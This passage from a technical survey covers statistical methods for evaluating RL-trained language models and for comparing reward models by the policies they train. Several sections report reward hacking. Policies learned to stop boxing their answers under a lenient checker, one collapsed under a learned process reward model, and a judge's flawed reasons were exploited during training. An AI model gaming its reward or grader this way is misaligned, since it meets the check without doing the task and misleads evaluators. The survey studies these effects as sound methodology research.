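By this test, the 5.3-point gain in *DeepSeekMath* is nearly four standard errors, and the 3.9-point gain that Gao and colleagues reported is about two and a half. Many published gains are smaller. Scores on single MMLU subjects are much noisier than scores on the whole test. In a subject with 100 questions, two scores near 69% must differ by about 13 points to be significant. An evaluator who tests all 57 subjects at the 5% level should also expect about three significant changes by chance.

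The formula assumes independent questions, so it doesn't hold if the evaluator adds several reworded versions of each problem, because a model that gets one version wrong will probably get the others wrong too. Miller gives a correction for related questions and applies it to MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but grouping the translations of each problem raised it to 1.62.

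### Paired tests

The 2.7-point threshold is too strict when both models answer the same questions. Most GSM8K problems are either easy for both models or hard for both, and they contribute nothing to the difference. A paired test uses only the problems whose result changed. If the trained policy newly solves b problems and newly fails c, then

gain = (b − c) / n

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

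If a policy solves 60 problems that the starting checkpoint failed and fails 40 that the checkpoint solved, the gain is 20/1,319, or 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.76. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 3.0 points and barely excludes zero. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good, is 0.045. An exact test, which computes the chance that 100 fair coin flips would split 60–40 or more unevenly, gives 0.057. Both tests are reasonable, but their results fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold, so the evidence for a real gain is weak.

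The same net gain can be much stronger or weaker, depending on how many results changed:

| Newly solved | Newly failed | Gain (points) | Standard error | Gain ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 0.76 | 2.0 |
| 110 | 90 | 1.5 | 1.07 | 1.4 |

A reader who has only the two accuracies can't tell these three cases apart and has to use the unpaired standard error, which is about 1.36 points in each. Miller therefore recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

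The same arithmetic shows in advance whether an experiment is worth running. For an experiment to have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true gain must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 2.1 points when the standard error is 0.76. If the true gain is only 1.5 points, the result will fail to reach significance about half the time.

### More answers per question

When the models sample their answers at random, part of the error in the score comes from that sampling. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this part. Miller considers a case where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, since the rest comes from the choice of questions. The evaluator must compute the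 standard error from the question averages, because treating four answers to each of 1,319 problems as 5,276 independent results would understate it.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the luck, unless people will use the model at that temperature. On a true-or-false test, the model would then always get a question right if it used to do so 55% of the time, and always get it wrong if it used to be right 45% of the time. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this triples the variance between questions. The average score can also change.

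For MMLU with letter scoring, the evaluator can score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct letter. This removes sampling noise, but the result is an average probability, not an accuracy.

### Repeated evaluations and changed settings

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed used for sampling. The same model's scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems, and by up to 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40.

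Changing the settings had effects of similar size. Average scores varied by up to 15 points across temperatures from 0 to 1, and by up to 8 points across values of top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens from sampling. One model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Two evaluation tools gave one model the same score, 26.6%, but gave another model 22.2% and 17.7%.

They then re-tested released models in a single set-up, with ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500. The ± figures are standard deviations over those runs:

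| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting checkpoint) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1, trained from it with reinforcement learning | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| DeepScaleR, trained from it with reinforcement learning | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting checkpoint) | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Oat-Zero-7B, trained from it with reinforcement learning | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
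| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 ± 3.9 | 82.9 ± 0.1 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement from Open-RS, although its developers had reported large gains. Of the models trained from R1-Distill 1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests. Reinforcement learning did help Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the version called Oat-Zero gained 15 points on MATH-500. Qwen's instruction-tuned version scored higher than Oat-Zero on that test but lower on AIME. It was trained on different data, so it is a looser control than a model given supervised training on the same problems.

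The seed results don't apply to the full GSM8K test, which has 44 times as many problems as AIME. At 85% accuracy, repeated sampling alone should give a standard deviation below 1 point on GSM8K. Most of the standard deviations on MATH-500 were already below 2 points. A larger test doesn't reduce the effect of changes in temperature, hardware or software, which can shift a model's true accuracy. Both models in a comparison should therefore run on the same machines with the same software.

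In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) looked at how often a single run gives the wrong ranking. They tested ten prompting and search strategies on one model, and twelve models with the same simple prompt, running each combination 30 times on six tasks from coding to sonnet writing. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in 77% of head-to-head runs, so running each strategy once would fail to show the better one ahead about a quarter of the time. The best model beat its nearest rival in 88% of head-to-head runs.

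Results varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7. This may be because most of these models ran on commercial services, which seldom guarantee identical results for identical requests. Potatmitis and colleagues also broke down the variance in the results for individual questions. Differences between whole runs accounted for about 1% of it, and about a quarter had no identified cause. If that quarter comes mostly from single questions changing between right and wrong, much of it would average out over 1,319 problems.

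### Variation between training runs

A paired test can show that one trained policy is better than its starting checkpoint, but it can't show that the training method would work again. A second training run would use the problems in a different order, sample different answers, and produce a different policy. Neither of the two studies above measured this variation between runs, because each trained model in them was a single release.

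In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Within each study, the methods being compared used the same training problems and evaluation samples for each seed, so every seed gave a paired difference. In one comparison, a method for choosing training problems gained an average of 1.9 points over 24 pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points between pairs. A single pair of runs could easily have shown a gain of 4 points or a small loss.

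Even six pairs can give a misleading result. On Qwen3-1.7B, the same method led by 1.0 point over six seeds, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 1.9, but over eighteen fresh seeds the difference was −0.04 points. When six seeds left another comparison unresolved, Singh and colleagues planned a new study on twelve fresh seeds and tested those alone. Adding seeds to the original six until the result became clear would have raised the chance of a false positive.

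More seeds do not make up for too few test problems. The main test had 200 MATH problems, with eight sampled answers to each. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method's gain of 0.8 points was clearly above zero across seeds, but the interval included zero when the analysis also resampled the test problems. A later study added 1,543 new problems and found the same 0.8-point gain, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.2 after resampling both seeds and problems.

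### A process reward at equal compute

Singh and colleagues mainly studied a process reward that needs no separate reward model. Their method cuts each answer at five fixed points, and the policy writes four new continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer estimates the chance of success from that point. Each segment's credit is the change in this estimate from the segment's start to its end. If three of four continuations succeed before a segment and one of four after it, the segment's credit is −0.5. Training adds this credit to the usual GRPO advantage. Singh and colleagues compared their method with GRPO using a plain answer check.

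The extra continuations made up 91% of all the tokens that the process reward's runs generated. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens on Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain GRPO made 584 updates and the process reward made 50. The result depended entirely on what the comparison held equal:

| What was equal | Process reward minus plain GRPO (points) | Seeds | Planned in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | +1.5 | 5 | No |
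| Generated tokens | −14.3 | 5 | Yes |
| Training time | −7.8 | 12 | No |
| Generated tokens, training on GSM8K | −9.8 | 3 | Yes |
| Training time, longer answers and longer runs | −3.3 | 8 | Yes |

The gap is smaller in GPU-hours than in tokens because each continuation token takes little GPU time. The software generates the continuations in large batches, and the policy never trains on them. A run took 0.14 GPU-hours with the process reward and 0.43 with plain GRPO.

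The lead at equal updates is uncertain. A separate study also compared methods at equal updates, but with a higher learning rate. In that study, a lightly weighted process reward scored within 3 points of plain GRPO, and a heavily weighted one lost 12.4 points.

The 380-token length limit, which cut off 73% of the starting model's answers, explains part of the 14.3-point deficit. Every run learned in part to finish within the limit, and plain GRPO had far more updates in which to learn this. With a 768-token limit, the deficit at equal token budgets was 6.6 points. When Singh and colleagues then gave the process reward as much training time as plain GRPO needed for its full token budget, the deficit was 3.3 points. A version that used less compute, with one continuation per cut, trailed by 1.1 points, with an interval from 2.8 points behind to 0.5 points ahead.

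The study therefore shows that this process reward was not worth its compute on small models. It doesn't rule out other designs, because the variants based on published methods differed from those methods in important details, such as where to place the cuts and how many continuations to sample.

### Planning the analysis and testing for no difference

Before each study, Singh and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses, main comparisons and statistical tests, a practice called preregistration. This prevents researchers from trying many comparisons and presenting the best one as the plan. The plans were kept in internal files rather than a public registry, so the only evidence of when they were written is the project's own file records. The equal-updates and first equal-time results in the table above came from unplanned analyses, and the paper marks them as exploratory.

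The plans also set margins for equivalence tests. A difference that isn't significant may be zero, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. An equivalence test distinguishes the two. The researcher chooses a margin, say 2 points, and tests whether the difference is significantly above −2 and significantly below +2. Both hold at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2.

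Three of the study's results show the possible outcomes. Two involve a learned critic, a simple predictor that estimates the chance of success from the policy's internal activations without generating continuations:

| Comparison with plain GRPO | Difference and 95% interval (points) | Differs from zero? | Within ±2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, credit for each segment, equal tokens | −0.4 (−1.2 to +0.3) | Not shown | Yes |
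| Critic, subtracted from the final reward, equal tokens | +0.7 (+0.2 to +1.2) | Yes | Yes |
| Process reward with one continuation per cut, equal time | −1.1 (−2.8 to +0.5) | Not shown | Not shown |

The second row is a real but small gain, which disappeared at equal training time. The third row is simply unresolved.

Equivalence tests suit MMLU because developers usually want to show that its score has not fallen. Suppose a trained policy newly solves 886 MMLU questions and newly fails 914. The change is −0.2 points with a standard error of 0.3, and the 90% interval runs from −0.7 to +0.3. The developer can conclude that any loss is probably smaller than 1 point, a stronger claim than "no significant change".

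### Controls for side effects

The method for choosing training problems shows how extra controls can change what a confirmed gain means. In each round, the method predicted the policy's chance of solving each of 24 candidate problems and trained mainly on those nearest to 50%, to avoid problems that give GRPO no training signal. With the same number of tokens, it raised Qwen3-0.6B's score by 1.7 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B's by 0.8. It also raised their GSM8K test scores by 1.3 and 1.1 points, respectively, although neither model had trained on GSM8K in these studies.

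The method also moves through the training problems three times as fast, which alone might have raised scores. Singh and colleagues tested this by choosing at random from the same 24 candidates, and the gain disappeared. They also checked whether plain GRPO had been learning too slowly. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling its learning rate raised its score by 1.9 points, which matched the new method. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same change lowered the score by about 3 points, but a learning rate that started high and fell to zero brought plain GRPO within half a point of the new method. A developer who tunes only the new method will often credit it with gains that tuning the old one would also have produced.

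The answer checker caused another side effect. The default checker looked for a boxed number and, if there was no box, accepted the last number in the answer. Because policies earned the reward either way, some gradually stopped boxing their answers. One Qwen3-4B run ended with 81.4% under this lenient checker and 0.4% under a strict one that required a box. In the worst-affected study, the two scores differed by more than 10 points in 49 of the 408 evaluations of plain GRPO. This drift could favour either side of a comparison, because it affected runs with and without the new method. Training with the strict checker prevented the drift in all 2,196 later evaluations and did not reduce accuracy.

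A learned reward model caused a much worse failure in a three-seed pilot by Singh and colleagues. They replaced the answer check with scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model that stayed frozen during training. The policy almost entirely stopped boxing its answers, and accuracy fell to 4.3%, compared with 40.8% for plain GRPO. Adding the answer check back alongside the reward model did not prevent the collapse. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of plain GRPO when they used the reward model only to estimate how well an answer was going and subtracted that estimate from the answer-check reward. If a developer had compared the trained model only with the starting checkpoint, they would have seen that training failed but not that the reward was responsible. The plain-GRPO runs show that it was, because they used the same seeds and training problems.

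### Choosing the checkpoint

Training produces a series of checkpoints, and developers often report the one with the highest test score. This inflates the gain even if they score every checkpoint honestly, because the highest score is partly due to luck.

Suppose training has no effect, so ten checkpoints all have the same true accuracy as the starting checkpoint. As in the earlier paired example, any two differ on about 100 GSM8K problems, so the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.76 points. Each checkpoint's own share of that noise has a standard deviation of 0.76/√2, or 0.54 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best checkpoint will appear to have gained about 0.8 points. It has about a one in seven chance of looking significantly better than the starting checkpoint, compared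 with one in forty for a checkpoint chosen in advance.

The paired test doesn't correct for the bias from choosing a checkpoint by its test score, because the test's formula assumes that the scores played no part in choosing the model. The same bias arises when a developer uses test scores to choose the learning rate, the prompt, the answer extractor or which of several training runs to report. With 20 checkpoints at each of three learning rates, the developer is choosing among 60 models, any of which could score well by luck.

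One solution is to fix the stopping point in advance. Singh and colleagues always used the first evaluation at or after the end of the token budget. However, a policy that peaked early and then overoptimized will look worse than it could have been. The alternative is to choose the checkpoint using separate problems. GSM8K has no official validation set, but a developer can hold back about 1,000 of its training problems, pick the checkpoint that does best on them, and run the test once. MMLU comes with validation questions. Both models should be selected the same way, so if the trained policy is the best of 20 checkpoints, the plain answer-checking baseline should be too.

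## Comparing reward models by the policies they train

A developer choosing among several reward models can train a policy with each and see which policy scores best. This is expensive, so most developers first test the reward models on a fixed set of answers. These tests predict best-of-n results fairly well, but they predict training results less well.

### Changing only the reward model

A swap experiment trains a separate policy with each reward model, using the same starting checkpoint, training prompts and algorithm. Everything else also stays the same, including the number of updates, the random seeds and the tuning effort. If the final scores differ by more than noise, the reward models are the cause.

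The scale of the scores also affects the comparison. Under the standard objective, the best policy depends on the score divided by the KL coefficient β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. At the same β, a policy trained on larger-scale scores would therefore be held less tightly to the starting checkpoint. Researchers avoid this by rescaling each reward model's scores to have a similar spread on a common set of answers.

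Which reward model trains the better policy can also depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared two 4-billion-parameter reward models, one used as released and one trained further as a judge. Both reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. The further-trained judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating, 803 in head-to-head comparisons. By step 460, that policy's rating had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained with the released model. A swap experiment should therefore report scores at several points in training, or choose each policy's checkpoint using separate validation problems.

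The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. In the largest swap experiment in this section, one training run for a policy of 7 or 8 billion parameters took about 48 hours on 32 GPUs. Comparing seven reward models on one such policy takes nearly 11,000 GPU-hours, not counting repeats with new seeds.

### Ranking accuracy, the cheap substitute

Ranking accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. If one answer to the florist problem ends in 24 and another in 22, a reward model that scores them 1.3 and 0.9 has ranked the pair correctly. Measuring ranking accuracy requires only a file of labeled answers, without training a policy.

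*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 1,865 prompts in six areas, including maths, factual accuracy and safety. For most prompts the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which lowers the risk that a reward model has already seen them. The best reward models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench, which has two answers per prompt.

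*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones by the same model, as they must in training. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes questions from MMLU-Pro and MATH. Four language models each answered their own random selection of questions, 32 times per question, and a program marked the answers. The researchers dropped most questions where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, then drew five pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from each remaining set of 32. The trained reward models they tested ranked between 54% and 77% of the MMLU-Pro pairs correctly, and between 63% and 79% of the MATH pairs.

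### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good guide to its best-of-n performance. Malik and colleagues had one 8-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each question from seven tests, including GSM8K, and used each of 113 reward models to pick the best. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87. Scores on the benchmark's maths section were especially good predictors of results on GSM8K and MATH. However, the reward models ranged from poor to excellent, which tends to raise a correlation, so the correlation is probably weaker among the few good ones a developer might choose between.

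The results were different when the team used the reward models for training. They ran PPO with 17 reward models, each time starting from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models produced weaker policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of about the same quality. These policies roughly matched a DPO model trained on the same preference data, which averaged 60.3.

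The levelling off may partly be because Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint over several training settings for each reward model. A reward model whose policy peaked early and then got worse was therefore scored at that peak, which would hide differences in how long each reward model stayed useful.

Even high-scoring reward models often failed when they came from a different base model than the policy. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, for example, was a poor match for the Tülu policy, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Results also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different sets of prompts. Changing the KL coefficient did not remove the gap. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model.

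Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a set-up in which they knew the true reward exactly. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels deliberately reversed for each. Each then took a turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the substitute achieved:

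share of gain = (true reward after training with the substitute − true reward at the start) / (true reward after training with the true reward − true reward at the start)

If training on the true reward raises that reward by 2.0 and training on the substitute raises it by 1.5, the share is 0.75. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. On maths prompts it was 0.61 for best-of-n but only 0.15 for PPO. The 0.15 is discouraging for anyone choosing a reward model for GSM8K, but the true reward was another model's score rather than a check of whether the answer was correct, and PPO ran without a KL penalty. The 90 pairs also came from only ten reward models, so they are far from independent.

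Wen and colleagues found that testing more answers per prompt strengthened the link between a reward model's test accuracy and the performance of the policy it trains, even when the total number of labelled answers stayed the same. For PPO, the most informative test pairs combined a very good answer with a middling one. This makes sense because a policy in training soon stops writing the worst answers, and the reward model must then distinguish among the better ones.

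Frick and colleagues found the weakest relationship between reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of the policies they train. They trained the same language model separately with several reward models and compared the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. One likely reason is that developers had begun to tune reward models to that benchmark.

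### Why equal accuracy can train unequal policies

In *R-Align* (2026), Lai, Huang and colleagues used two language models as judges to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had accuracies within 0.7 points of each other on three benchmarks. The training reward rose steadily with both judges, but on outside tests the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B, while its average score collapsed with RRM-32B.

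The team also checked the reasons the judges wrote for their verdicts. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Accuracy can miss a cue that the policy later exploits. For example, a judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic answer but cite its bullet points. The benchmark would count that verdict as correct, but a policy trained with this judge would learn to write bullet points. Two judges are too few to prove that poor reasons caused the collapse.

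Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this gap largely determines how fast the policy learns. They measure it with reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a question. When the variance is low, the policy's likely answers all receive nearly the same score, so the update barely favours any of them.

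Suppose a policy has only two possible answers to a question, one right and one wrong, and gives each a probability of 50%. Reward model A scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and reward model B scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the pair correctly. For a policy that gives the right answer probability p,

reward variance = p(1 − p) × gap²

change in log-odds per update = learning rate × p(1 − p) × gap

With a learning rate of 1 and no KL penalty, the two reward models compare as follows:

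| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the scores | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Reward variance at the start | 0.0001 | 0.16 |
| Chance of the right answer after one update | 50.1% | 55.0% |
| Updates needed to reach 90% | about 660 | 17 |

A less accurate reward model can be the better choice for a short run. Suppose B ranks the answers correctly on 80% of the questions and reverses them on the other 20%, and the policy learns each question separately. After 17 updates, B's policy averages 74% and A's averages 52%. But B's policy cannot exceed 80%, and A's overtakes it after about 320 updates.

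Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for language models. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. But such a model is always the best possible choice for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

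To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A separate reward model served as the true reward. They built one artificial reward model that kept the true ranking but shrank the gaps, and trained others on varying mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset:

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
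|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained on a half-and-half mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial reward model with small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The artificial reward model, which was perfectly accurate but designed to train policies slowly, raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, gains from the learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse. After one pass, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its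 correlation with accuracy alone was negative, probably in large part because of the artificial model.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. High variance alone did not ensure a large gain in true reward. One small reward model had the highest variance on every policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to improve the true reward much.

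A developer can measure reward variance before training by sampling several answers to each training problem, scoring them, and averaging the per-problem variances. This variance matters less for GRPO than for PPO or RLOO because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two answers, the higher-scoring one gets an advantage of +1 whether the gap is 0.02 or 0.8. This removes the slowdown in the two-answer example, but gives tiny gaps that may be accidental as much weight as large ones.

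### Ranking errors that do no harm

Ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some mistakes hardly affect training. An answer generally gains probability only if its score is above the policy's current average. If two bad answers score below average, the policy usually moves away from both, so their order makes little difference. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never writes also has little effect.

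A reward model's error can even help when it steers the policy away from a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. The policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 30% and 69%, so its average reward is −0.44. Training raises each answer in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. This product is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best one. The mediocre answer's probability therefore grows much faster, and the policy can stay stuck on that answer for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves straight towards the best one.

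Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small language model that had to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half credit for following either one could leave the policy following only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. GSM8K answers are scored as right or wrong, so none are mediocre in this sense, and helpful errors of this kind matter more for rewards that give partial credit.

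Their harm-aware accuracy counts an example as correct if every rejected answer scores below either the preferred answer, as in ordinary accuracy, or the policy's average score. Suppose the policy's average is 0.6, the preferred answer scores 0.3 and the rejected one 0.4. Ordinary accuracy counts an error, but harm-aware accuracy does not. If the rejected answer scored 0.7, both would count an error.

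Harm-aware accuracy does not count some harmful mistakes on tests where each question has a single correct answer. If the preferred answer in this example is a correct GSM8K solution, a score of 0.3 pushes the policy away from it, but the measure does not count this as a mistake.

Shang and colleagues tested the measure with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. It usually predicted the rise in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations were all below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. A developer can use such measures to discard poor reward models, but must still train policies to choose among the rest.

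### POLAR: seven reward models and their scores

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a swap experiment that includes GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. The team's own reward model, POLAR, scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt. They pretrained it on sets of three texts, two from one language model and one from another, and it learned to give the two from the same model a higher score as a pair. They then fine-tuned it on 150,000 sets of human-ranked answers.

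They trained policies by PPO with two sizes of POLAR and five conventional reward models. The 1.25 million prompts came mainly from general chat datasets, so neither GSM8K nor MMLU-Pro was the main target. The scores below, in per cent, are averages over several seeds:

| Reward model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMLU-Pro |
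|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 83.40 | 49.57 | 91.13 | 55.33 |
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | 83.02 | 48.11 | 88.70 | 52.30 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | 83.09 | 47.53 | 89.84 | 54.89 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 85.06 | 50.14 | 90.45 | 55.54 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 82.49 | 49.84 | 91.05 | 55.34 |
| WorldPM-72B | 85.52 | 50.68 | 91.40 | 55.48 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 85.82 | 51.57 | 91.58 | 55.97 |
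| POLAR-7B | 88.40 | 52.66 | 92.19 | 56.65 |

The choice of reward model moved Llama's GSM8K score by up to 5.9 points and its MMLU-Pro score by up to 5.1. A GSM8K difference must exceed about 2.7 points for Llama and 2.2 for Qwen to be statistically significant under the unpaired standard-error formula. The threshold for MMLU-Pro is about 1.3 points because it has over 12,000 questions.

On GSM8K, only POLAR-7B clearly improved Llama, by 5.0 points. On MMLU-Pro, POLAR-1.8B and POLAR-7B raised Llama's score by 2.0 and 3.1 points, while the two InternLM2 reward models lowered it by 1.5 and 2.0. Qwen's scores changed less, though InternLM2-Reward-7B lowered them by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 3.0 on MMLU-Pro, and POLAR-7B raised its MMLU-Pro score by 1.3. The other 20 of the 28 changes are within sampling error. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results among 28, so Qwen's GSM8K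 loss and MMLU-Pro gain, which are barely significant, are weak evidence.

Llama trained with POLAR-7B scored 2.9 points higher on GSM8K and 2.0 points higher on MMLU-Pro than Llama trained with WorldPM-72B, the best of the conventional reward models. Both differences exceed sampling error, but the corresponding differences for Qwen, 0.8 and 1.2 points, do not. The published averages do not show how much scores vary between training runs, so the sampling error here covers only the choice of test questions. With results for individual questions, a paired test might confirm some of the smaller differences.

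The experiment also offers a check on ranking accuracy, because Frick and colleagues had tested four of the same reward models on MMLU-Pro answers:

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy on MMLU-Pro pairs | Llama's MMLU-Pro score after training | Qwen's MMLU-Pro score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | 68% | 47.53 | 54.89 |
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | 67% | 48.11 | 52.30 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 64% | 50.14 | 55.54 |
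| Skywork-Reward-27B | 54% | 49.84 | 55.34 |

The policies trained with the two reward models that were better at recognising correct MMLU-Pro answers scored worse on MMLU-Pro than those trained with the other two. A developer who chose a reward model by its accuracy on MMLU-Pro would therefore have got a policy that did worse on the same test. However, four reward models are too few to establish a rule, and the policies were trained mostly on chat prompts.

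A mismatch between the base models of the reward model and the policy, which Malik and colleagues found harmful, may explain part of this. When Dou and colleagues used the InternLM2 reward models to train a policy from the same family, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, its MMLU-Pro score rose slightly, from 57.49 to about 58. But the mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because POLAR also started from an InternLM model and helped all the policies.

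POLAR's results also show that reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies that perform differently. A 7-billion-parameter version without POLAR's pretraining predicted human preferences about as well as POLAR-7B (76.5% against 76.3%), but the policy trained with it averaged 2.4 points lower across 20 tests than the one trained with POLAR-7B.

### Whether the reference answers made the comparison unequal

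During policy training, POLAR compared each answer with a reference written by GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3. On a maths problem, a reference from such a model is close to an answer key. Dou and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by testing each conventional reward model with and without the reference in its prompt and keeping the better result. Results were consistently better without the reference, probably because these reward models had never been trained to use one. The published comparison is therefore between POLAR with references and the other reward models without them.

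In one of the paper's examples, the reference supplied both the right answer and a style to imitate. The question was how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference was a short answer giving the correct count of three. POLAR-7B scored an exact copy of the reference at 0.69, a reworded correct answer at −1.34, a correct answer that first counted letter by letter at −6.48, and a short wrong answer at −9.52.

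Further runs on InternLM3-8B-Instruct separate some of these effects. The three reward models below have 7 billion parameters and used the same human rankings:

| Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Average of 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 90.22 | 57.49 | 56.49 |
| Supervised training on the references | 89.76 | 54.74 | 56.44 |
| Conventional reward model, no references | 90.90 | 58.13 | 59.73 |
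| Reward model with references, no POLAR pretraining | 90.60 | 58.92 | 60.76 |
| POLAR-7B with references | 91.96 | 59.98 | 63.18 |

Training the policy to imitate the references did not improve it and lowered its MMLU-Pro score by 2.8 points, so the gains did not come simply from seeing better answers. Giving the reward model references changed the GSM8K score by −0.3 points, MMLU-Pro by +0.8 and the 20-test average by +1.0. Adding POLAR's pretraining then raised these scores by 1.4, 1.1 and 2.4 points. This last comparison is the fairest in the study because both reward models had the same references. It favours POLAR, but the GSM8K and MMLU-Pro differences are within sampling error.

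These runs used a policy that already scored 90% on GSM8K. Dou and colleagues did not repeat them on Llama, where POLAR-7B's gain was largest, at 5.0 points. They also did not train a policy using a simple program that compares the policy's final number with the one in the reference. Without that control on Llama, the 5.0 points are the combined effect of POLAR and its references, and a simple answer check might have produced some of the gain.

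## Whether a higher maths score means better reasoning

The scores compared so far count only final answers. A policy can gain on GSM8K without writing better steps, or without solving any problem it couldn't already solve given enough attempts. Pan and colleagues warn that a benchmark gain may reflect quirks of the training pipeline instead of better reasoning. Researchers have had people or models grade the steps, and have sampled many answers per problem to see which problems a policy can solve at all.

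### Right answers from wrong steps

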